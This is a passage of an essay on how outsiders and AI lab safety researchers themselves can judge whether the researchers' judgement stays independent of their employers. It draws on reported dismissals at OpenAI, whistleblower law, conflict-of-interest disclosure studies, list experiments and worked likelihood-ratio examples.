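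Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of 8 October by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. It also says that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

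Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch bad behaviour. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All three denied being the source of a news article about OpenAI's latest models and said the article had damaged their work.

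More details emerged later in October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs, and police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The arrest might help explain why the company was nervous about leaks. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

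The disappearing messages don't show who is right, because someone might use them either to leak a model's design or to complain about her boss in private. They also make the dispute harder to resolve, since the researchers can't use deleted messages to prove they shared nothing secret.

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to answer their questions by 13 November. According to their letter, two employees had reportedly warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from one of the same lawmakers didn't mention those warnings, Constantin reports.

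The dismissals could frighten other employees even if OpenAI was right to make them. If staff knew that the three had sent a secret design to an outsider, they could avoid doing that and keep talking to METR. Because they don't know which rule the three broke, their safest course is to avoid outside researchers. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to explain clearly how its employees may work with external safety organisations. That would help whichever account is true, and OpenAI could do it without revealing anything about the three.

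Fear of outside contact could also affect what researchers believe, since it works against precautions like Carlsmith's. If lab researchers stop talking to people like Greenblatt, they will hear less of the informed outside criticism that Shlegeris values.

### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has banned companies that train frontier models from retaliating against some employees who report dangers. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic under the Act if it involves an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

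The Act covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or certain colleagues who can investigate. It doesn't cover telling a journalist, METR or a friend at Redwood. It also wouldn't usually help a researcher who only suspects that her team rushed its tests, although the public might benefit from hearing about her suspicion long before anyone could call the danger catastrophic.

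Some broader laws fill part of the gap. Since Anthropic's listing, its staff should have the federal protection given to public company employees who report suspected shareholder fraud. This could cover a researcher who believed the company had misled investors about a model's dangers. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they can protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act. British law, which applies to DeepMind's staff in London, protects reports of danger to health and safety but sets stricter conditions for taking them to the press.

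### Measuring what people hold back

Nobody knows how many lab employees hold opinions they won't state publicly. The DeepMind researcher said he would be shocked if more than 50, out of thousands, were willing to ask for a shutdown of every lab, including their own. Korbak and colleagues mention in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Pacing is presumably a milder request than a shutdown, and each signatory was safer because so many others had signed. A petition also can't show how many people agreed with it but were afraid to sign.

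A list experiment can estimate how many staff hold an opinion without asking any of them to admit to it. Political scientists have used the method to study racial prejudice, which people often deny when asked directly. At a lab, a survey would randomly divide the staff into two groups. The first group would see four harmless statements, such as "I have changed teams in the past year", and report only how many they agree with. The second group would do the same with those four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "My company should stop training larger models".

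If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about half of the staff agree with the sensitive statement, because each person who agrees with it adds one to her count. Nobody, including the employer, can tell whether a person who answered "three" was one of them. If only 20% say openly that they agree, about another 30% of the staff agree but don't say so openly.

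A lab could also find out who people are hiding this opinion from by asking some employees the sensitive question directly in a named internal poll, and others in a survey that publishes their names. If 35% agree in the internal poll and 20% in the public survey, then 15 of the 30 hidden percentage points represent employees who hide the opinion even from colleagues, and the other 15 represent those who share it at work but not outside.

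Someone who truthfully answers "five" reveals that she agrees with every statement on the list, including the sensitive one. The survey can prevent this by including two harmless statements that can't both be true, such as "I joined the company this year" and "I have worked here for more than three years".

The method also needs a lot of people, because the harmless statements add noise. With 1,334 responses, as many as Anthropic's survey on expectations got, the 50% estimate would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, assuming individual counts typically differed from the average by about one. With only 200 safety researchers, the margin would be about 28 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 22% to 78%. Several labs would have to survey their safety staff together to get a useful answer. On most subjects where researchers have tried the method, the hidden share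 has been much smaller than 30 points, which would be even harder to detect.

A list experiment cannot uncover a worry that a researcher has talked herself out of, because she will honestly leave it out when she counts the statements she agrees with.

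## What reasons a researcher can give for being trusted more than their peers

A reason for trusting a safety researcher should count only if researchers with independent judgement offer it more often than those whose judgement is distorted. Researchers who want outsiders to trust them often begin by saying that the job hasn't affected their judgement. This may be sincere, but it fails the test because a colleague whose judgement has shifted would say the same. A reason is most useful to outsiders if it is legible, meaning that they can check it without relying on the researcher's word.

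### How much a reason should count

In an invented example, 300 out of 1,000 safety researchers have kept independent judgement. A stranger who meets one of the 1,000 and knows nothing else should put the chance that the researcher is independent at 30%.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers are independent, and 20% of them refuse equity, compared with 4% of the others. Then 60 independent researchers and 28 others refuse it, so a researcher who has refused equity has a 68% chance of being independent, up from 30%. The likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears when a claim is true than when it is false. Here it is 20% divided by 4%, or five.

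Now suppose that 90% of the independent researchers sincerely say they feel no influence from their employer, and so do 85% of the others. Of the 865 people who say this, 270 are independent, or 31%. The share among all the researchers is 30%, so the stranger learns almost nothing from their answers.

Keeping equity is weak evidence against a researcher. In this example, 912 people keep their equity, and 240 of them (26%) are independent. A critic who dismissed everyone with equity would also dismiss most of the independent researchers.

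Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several good signs can overstate the evidence when the signs tend to occur together. If half of the independent researchers live well below their salaries and a quarter of the others do, frugality has a likelihood ratio of two, and multiplying it by the five for refusing equity would bring the estimate to 81%. But people who refuse equity have less to spend, and many were probably frugal already. If 95% of the independent refusers live frugally and 90% of the other refusers do, learning that a refuser is frugal raises the estimate only from 68% to 69%.

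A researcher may publish her views, write down when she would quit and have dinner with critics. All three habits may come from a conscientious temperament, or from friends who admire such habits, so they may not be separate pieces of evidence that she is independent. To judge how much each additional habit adds, a stranger should look at people who already have the others and ask how much more common it is among those who are independent than among those who are not.

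### Giving up the money

Refusing equity can mean giving up millions of dollars, and it is hard to fake if the employer confirms it. But the sacrifice is smaller for someone who is already rich, and colleagues, status, secrecy and belief in the company's mission can still influence the researcher's judgement.

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 post, argues that labs should use cash to pay the people who judge whether a model is safe. If a lab did this, owning no shares would no longer distinguish one evaluator from another. But the policy would reduce the financial conflict of interest for all of them, which matters more than helping outsiders identify the most principled ones.

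A researcher's promise to donate her equity is a weaker reason to trust her than refusing it would be. A binding promise to give it all away can cost her as much as refusing it, but she may still want the share price to rise so that her charities receive more, and Anthropic's donation match can strengthen that wish. A promise she can withdraw costs her nothing until she donates. Fortune's (2026) article on the 80% pledge by Anthropic's founders notes critics' complaint that most signers of the Giving Pledge, a similar promise by billionaires, haven't yet followed through.

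Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, giving up shares that would have begun to vest at six, Axios reported. He told the outlet that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, so a warning about both companies could have cost him more money.

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) gave him credit for this but complained that he offered no documents and no examples of executives ignoring a warning. Both points are fair. The lost shares are good evidence that he believed what he said, but they don't show that he was right or give a regulator anything to investigate.

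Some precautions protect a researcher's independence but are weak evidence of it. Jason, the commenter who questioned Elmore about her advice to quit, suggested that people who join a lab anyway could live well below their salaries and save most of the difference, so that they never need the job to maintain their standard of living. He also suggested keeping enough friends and support outside the lab that leaving wouldn't mean losing them. Both ideas are sensible, and the second addresses a social pressure to stay that refusing equity doesn't.

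But strangers can't easily see how someone lives or who her friends are. Savings have also mattered less for long-serving Anthropic staff since the company went public in November 2026. They could sell some of their shares on the first day, so many can probably afford to leave anyway. And living cheaply won't stop someone from wanting another $5 million in shares.

### When shares make a warning more credible

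Equity in her lab makes a researcher's reassurances less credible, but it can make her warnings more credible, because she loses money if people listen to them. Another invented example shows both effects. A lab's researchers assess 500 models, 100 of which are dangerous.

A researcher without shares warns about 70 of the 100 dangerous models and 40 of the 400 safe ones. A researcher with shares needs more convincing before she speaks up, so she warns about 40 of the dangerous models and 8 of the safe ones. Her warnings are right 83% of the time, compared with 64% for her colleague. But she approves 60 dangerous models, compared with her colleague's 30.

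If someone with a large shareholding in a lab says its model is too dangerous to release, her audience should take her very seriously. That isn't a reason for labs to have shareholders run their safety tests, because the tests are mainly meant to catch dangerous models, and shareholders have a financial reason not to report them. Her warning is also more credible only if the audience believes it will hurt the company, and many people think talk of extinction is good for an AI company's business.

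### Admitting the conflict

A researcher who keeps her shares can at least tell people about them. This is easy to do, but it may do harm. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave worse advice than those who kept it hidden.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment, in which 147 Carnegie Mellon University students acted as estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed how much money was in six jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave each estimator a written suggestion.

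Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately. Others had a conflict of interest because they earned more if the estimator guessed high. In roughly half of the sessions with conflicted advisers, a note in large bold type on the form disclosed this incentive to the estimator. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16.

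The advisers also gave private estimates and were rewarded for accuracy. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed, and those with a disclosed one suggested over $7 more. Cain and his co-authors think some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and others felt less guilty about exaggerating because they had given fair warning. Estimators did discount the advice, but not enough to offset the exaggeration.

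Later experiments mostly support the finding about advisers. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, had 97 advisers tell people how many dots in a large grid were filled in. Advisers with a hidden conflict overstated the right answer, 409, by 29 on average, and those with a disclosed conflict overstated it by 92. Sah later repeated another of Cain's experiments, on house prices, and again found that disclosure made advice more biased. She found little sign that disclosure made clients' own estimates worse, but when she combined her results with the original ones, clients ended up with less money under disclosure.

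By contrast, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* reports an experiment in which advisers didn't find deception any more acceptable after disclosure. Sah found that disclosure can reduce bias where people expect advisers to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the experiments most favourable to disclosure involved advisers who were plainly lying, which a biased safety researcher usually isn't doing.

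Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. In a second experiment, Sah and Loewenstein let 101 advisers choose between $5 if the client guessed accurately and $10 if the client guessed far too high. When clients wouldn't learn of the choice, 63% of advisers took the conflicted deal, compared with 33% when clients would.

Refusing the conflict of interest was also a good sign of honest advice. Advisers who refused it gave estimates that averaged less than 14 dots below the true number. Those who accepted it averaged 99 dots too high when clients didn't know about it and 52 too high when they did. We can't tell from the experiment whether honest people refused the conflict or whether refusing it removed the temptation, but the client benefits either way.

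A lab researcher can usually turn down equity or sell it once the rules allow. If every safety paper had to list its authors' shareholdings, some authors might prefer to have nothing to list. Readers would still need care, because people can take a disclosure as a sign of honesty. *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015) found that people discounted conflicted advice more when they learned that the law required the adviser to disclose the conflict. A researcher could therefore state the size of her holding and when it vests, and leave out how carefully she has thought about the conflict.

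### Conditions for leaving

Jason's most demanding suggestion was that people who join a lab publicly commit to yellow lines, at which they would seriously consider leaving, and red lines, at which they would have to leave. One Anthropic employee did something close to this by writing down personal commitments, some before joining and some as new topics arose, and publishing a sample of them.

The employee would quit if they concluded that Anthropic was bad for the world overall, or if they lost trust in its leaders' integrity. They would also quit if the Long-Term Benefit Trust were abolished without a good replacement, or if Anthropic severely or wilfully violated its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of more capable models, or misled the public about it. When judging whether a condition had been met, they would not treat pay or pledged donations as a reason to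 stay.

The condition about the policy had a test of sorts in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that moved away from hard commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the old text allowed it to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepts that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

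Critics asked the employee whether the condition had now been met. The employee said no, because changing a policy is different from violating it, and thought the new version was a better response to the situation. Violations would include knowingly misleading people in a risk report, hiding too much of the report from outside reviewers, or retaliating against someone who reported a breach.

Those examples make the condition clearer, and the employee's reading is defensible. But a condition that applies only if a company breaks its policy offers little protection if the company can change the policy first. One critic asked what the condition added to simply trusting the leadership. Another thought that many people had understood the policy as a promise, so Anthropic had misled the public by not correcting them, and the condition had arguably been met after all. (Karnofsky's admission gives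 this critic some support.)

The condition about the Trust has a similar gap. Another participant in the discussion argued that the Trust had the formal power to appoint most of the board but didn't seem to exert much influence in practice. If so, the Trust could become useless without anyone abolishing it.

A researcher could close some of these gaps by attaching a copy of the policy in force when she wrote the condition. If the company later weakened the policy, she would have to explain to someone else why she was staying. She might still have a good explanation. Karnofsky argues that commitments made in advance can force people into actions that no longer help, because AI changes too fast for anyone to foresee which rules will be wise.

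He also writes that the company's risk assessments had felt "subject to distortive pressures" as it prepared for the old policy's stricter requirements. Personal conditions have the same problem. If a researcher will lose her job and $5 million in unvested shares once a condition is met, she has a strong reason to decide that it hasn't been.

So someone else should decide whether the condition has been met. She could ask two people outside the lab to do it, and choose events they can see for themselves, such as the release of a model without a safety report. Crossing a yellow line could require only that she spend an afternoon defending her decision to stay. She would find it easier to admit she had reached a line if that didn't immediately mean losing her job.

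A researcher's list of conditions for resigning is weak evidence to a stranger if it is untested, because anyone can write one. Stronger evidence would be a researcher who resigned when one of their published conditions was met. No frontier lab researcher appears to have cited such a condition when resigning.

### Disagreeing in public

Public disagreement is stronger evidence when the speaker risks something by voicing it. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him that AI could kill everyone. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so.

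Few companies would enjoy hearing that from the person in charge of the problem, but Anthropic tolerates such statements and may even benefit from them. An outsider might conclude that a company that lets a senior scientist speak this way must be listening to him, and so trust the company more. Hubinger's statements could have this effect even if he is completely sincere.

Hubinger's statement is decent evidence that he hasn't adopted a comfortable view of the danger, but much weaker evidence that his view affects what Anthropic does. To judge his influence, a stranger would want to know whether the company had ever delayed or changed something because of him.

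A researcher usually risks more by disagreeing with a particular decision than by giving a general warning. Many people at Anthropic say that AI might destroy humanity, so she can say it too without standing out. If she says that her employer should have delayed its last model because a monitor was failing, she criticises colleagues who are named or easy to identify, and she may need permission to mention the monitor at all. If an outsider finds only general warnings on record, the rules may have stopped the researcher from being more specific.

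Speaking out is also stronger evidence of independence when few others have done so. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that more than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. Once hundreds have signed, adding another name carries little risk. Suppose 40% of independent researchers and 20% of the others would sign at that point. A signature then has a likelihood ratio of two in favour of independence. If 5% of independent researchers and 0.5% of the others would have been among the first ten to sign, an early signature has a ratio of ten.

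A change of mind that hurts the employer can also be a good sign, for example if a researcher announces that the monitor she built last year fails on newer models. But she should show all of her changes of mind, not a selection. If she has changed her mind ten times at the lab and eight of the changes suited the company, the other two are weak evidence of her independence. The eight might all have been justified, but a stranger needs to see them and the evidence behind each to judge that.

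### Records that other people can check

A researcher's publications from before she joined a lab are hard to fake, because she can't go back and write them later. But having them is a weak sign of independence, since people whose views later drift may have published just as much. They are more useful for comparison with her later views, though they can't help with questions nobody had thought of when she wrote them.

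Forecasts can provide continuing evidence about her judgement after she joins. Suppose a researcher registers 20 forecasts on matters where her employer has a stake. If she is unbiased, each error is equally likely to favour the company or go against it. Suppose a distorted researcher's errors favour the company three quarters of the time. About 87% of unbiased researchers would have 12 or fewer of their 20 errors favour the company, compared with only 10% of distorted ones. That record has a likelihood ratio of about 8.5, and would raise the stranger's estimate from 30% to 79%.

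That assumes the errors are independent. One surprise, such as a model far more capable than anyone expected, could push ten errors in the same direction. Twenty forecasts about one release might then provide no more evidence than three or four independent ones. She would also have to register every forecast with someone else beforehand, or she could quietly drop the embarrassing ones. And a good record wouldn't show whether she was avoiding awkward research or telling the public less than she believed.

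Outside reviewers with access to the model can catch some of what forecasts miss. A reviewer who reads the raw results before the researcher's summary can notice if the summary leaves out an alarming test. A good review is hard to fake if someone other than the lab chose the reviewer. But the researcher usually can't arrange this alone, because the company controls access, and the OpenAI dismissals show that working with outside reviewers can be risky.

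To address this, a critic of Anthropic's governance proposed that someone on the alignment science team report regularly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, ideally as the Trust's employee so that Anthropic couldn't fire them. This person would hold no equity and would be publicly named. They would still spend every day with Anthropic staff and might come to think like them, but they would not depend on the company financially and would know the models better than a visitor could.

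### What should convince the researcher herself

A researcher has evidence about herself that strangers can't see. She may remember losing a promotion because she opposed a release. She may also know that she refused equity mainly because she had inherited a fortune, which makes the refusal weaker evidence of her independence than others would think. So she can reasonably trust herself either more or less than a stranger would.

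But she is a poor judge of this evidence, because people miss much of their own bias. She will more easily remember the three meetings where she objected than the twelve where she stayed quiet. She should give her feeling of being unaffected about as little weight as strangers do.

Researchers can learn more about their own biases from a comparison than from introspection. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey describes considering a job on Google DeepMind's safety team. He thought he cared little about the money, but as a precaution he promised himself and several people close to him that he would donate everything he earned above what a less lucrative job would pay. He became much less interested in the job almost at once, though he didn't have an offer. He still couldn't feel the money influencing him, and recognized its influence only by comparing his interest before and after the promise.

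One reader suggested that the thought of making huge donations may be unpleasant in itself, which could explain part of the change. Another, who was also looking at lab jobs, said they felt indifferent to pay, roughly as Bailey had believed he did. His experience gave him a good reason to distrust that feeling, though it can't show how money affects anyone else, and strangers have only his word for it. Anyone considering such a job could try the same promise before applying.

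A researcher inside a lab can make a similar comparison. Before opening the results of a safety test, she can write down the score at which she would recommend a delay. If the model does worse than that and she wants to move the threshold, she has learned something about her judgement that she would probably have missed if she had read the results first. She might still be right to move it, but she should have to persuade a colleague who saw the original number.

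### A record to keep from the first day

Jason's first suggestion to people joining a lab was to plan how to evaluate, as objectively as possible, whether the lab was influencing them. He asked what such a plan would look like. A short written record would be a good start, and keeping most of it would take less than an hour a month.

On the first day, the researcher would write down:

- her estimates of the main risks from AI, with her reasons and what would change her mind
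- how much she trusts her new employer and its main rivals
- what she would lose by leaving in one year and in two, including unvested shares and any donation match
- her yellow and red lines, a copy of any company policy they mention, and the names of the people who will decide whether she has reached them

Each month she would add a few forecasts, including some on questions where the company has nothing at stake. She would note any decision she disagreed with, whether she said so, to whom, and what happened. If she dropped a project or softened a public statement, she would write down the reason the same day, before she had time to come up with a better-sounding one. When she changed her mind about a risk, she would record the evidence and whether the new view suited her employer.

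Anything confidential would have to stay on the company's systems, where she might lose access to it if she left. She could give the rest, with dates, to a friend who doesn't work in AI and has no reason to flatter her. Every six months the friend would compare the first entry with the latest and ask her to explain the differences.
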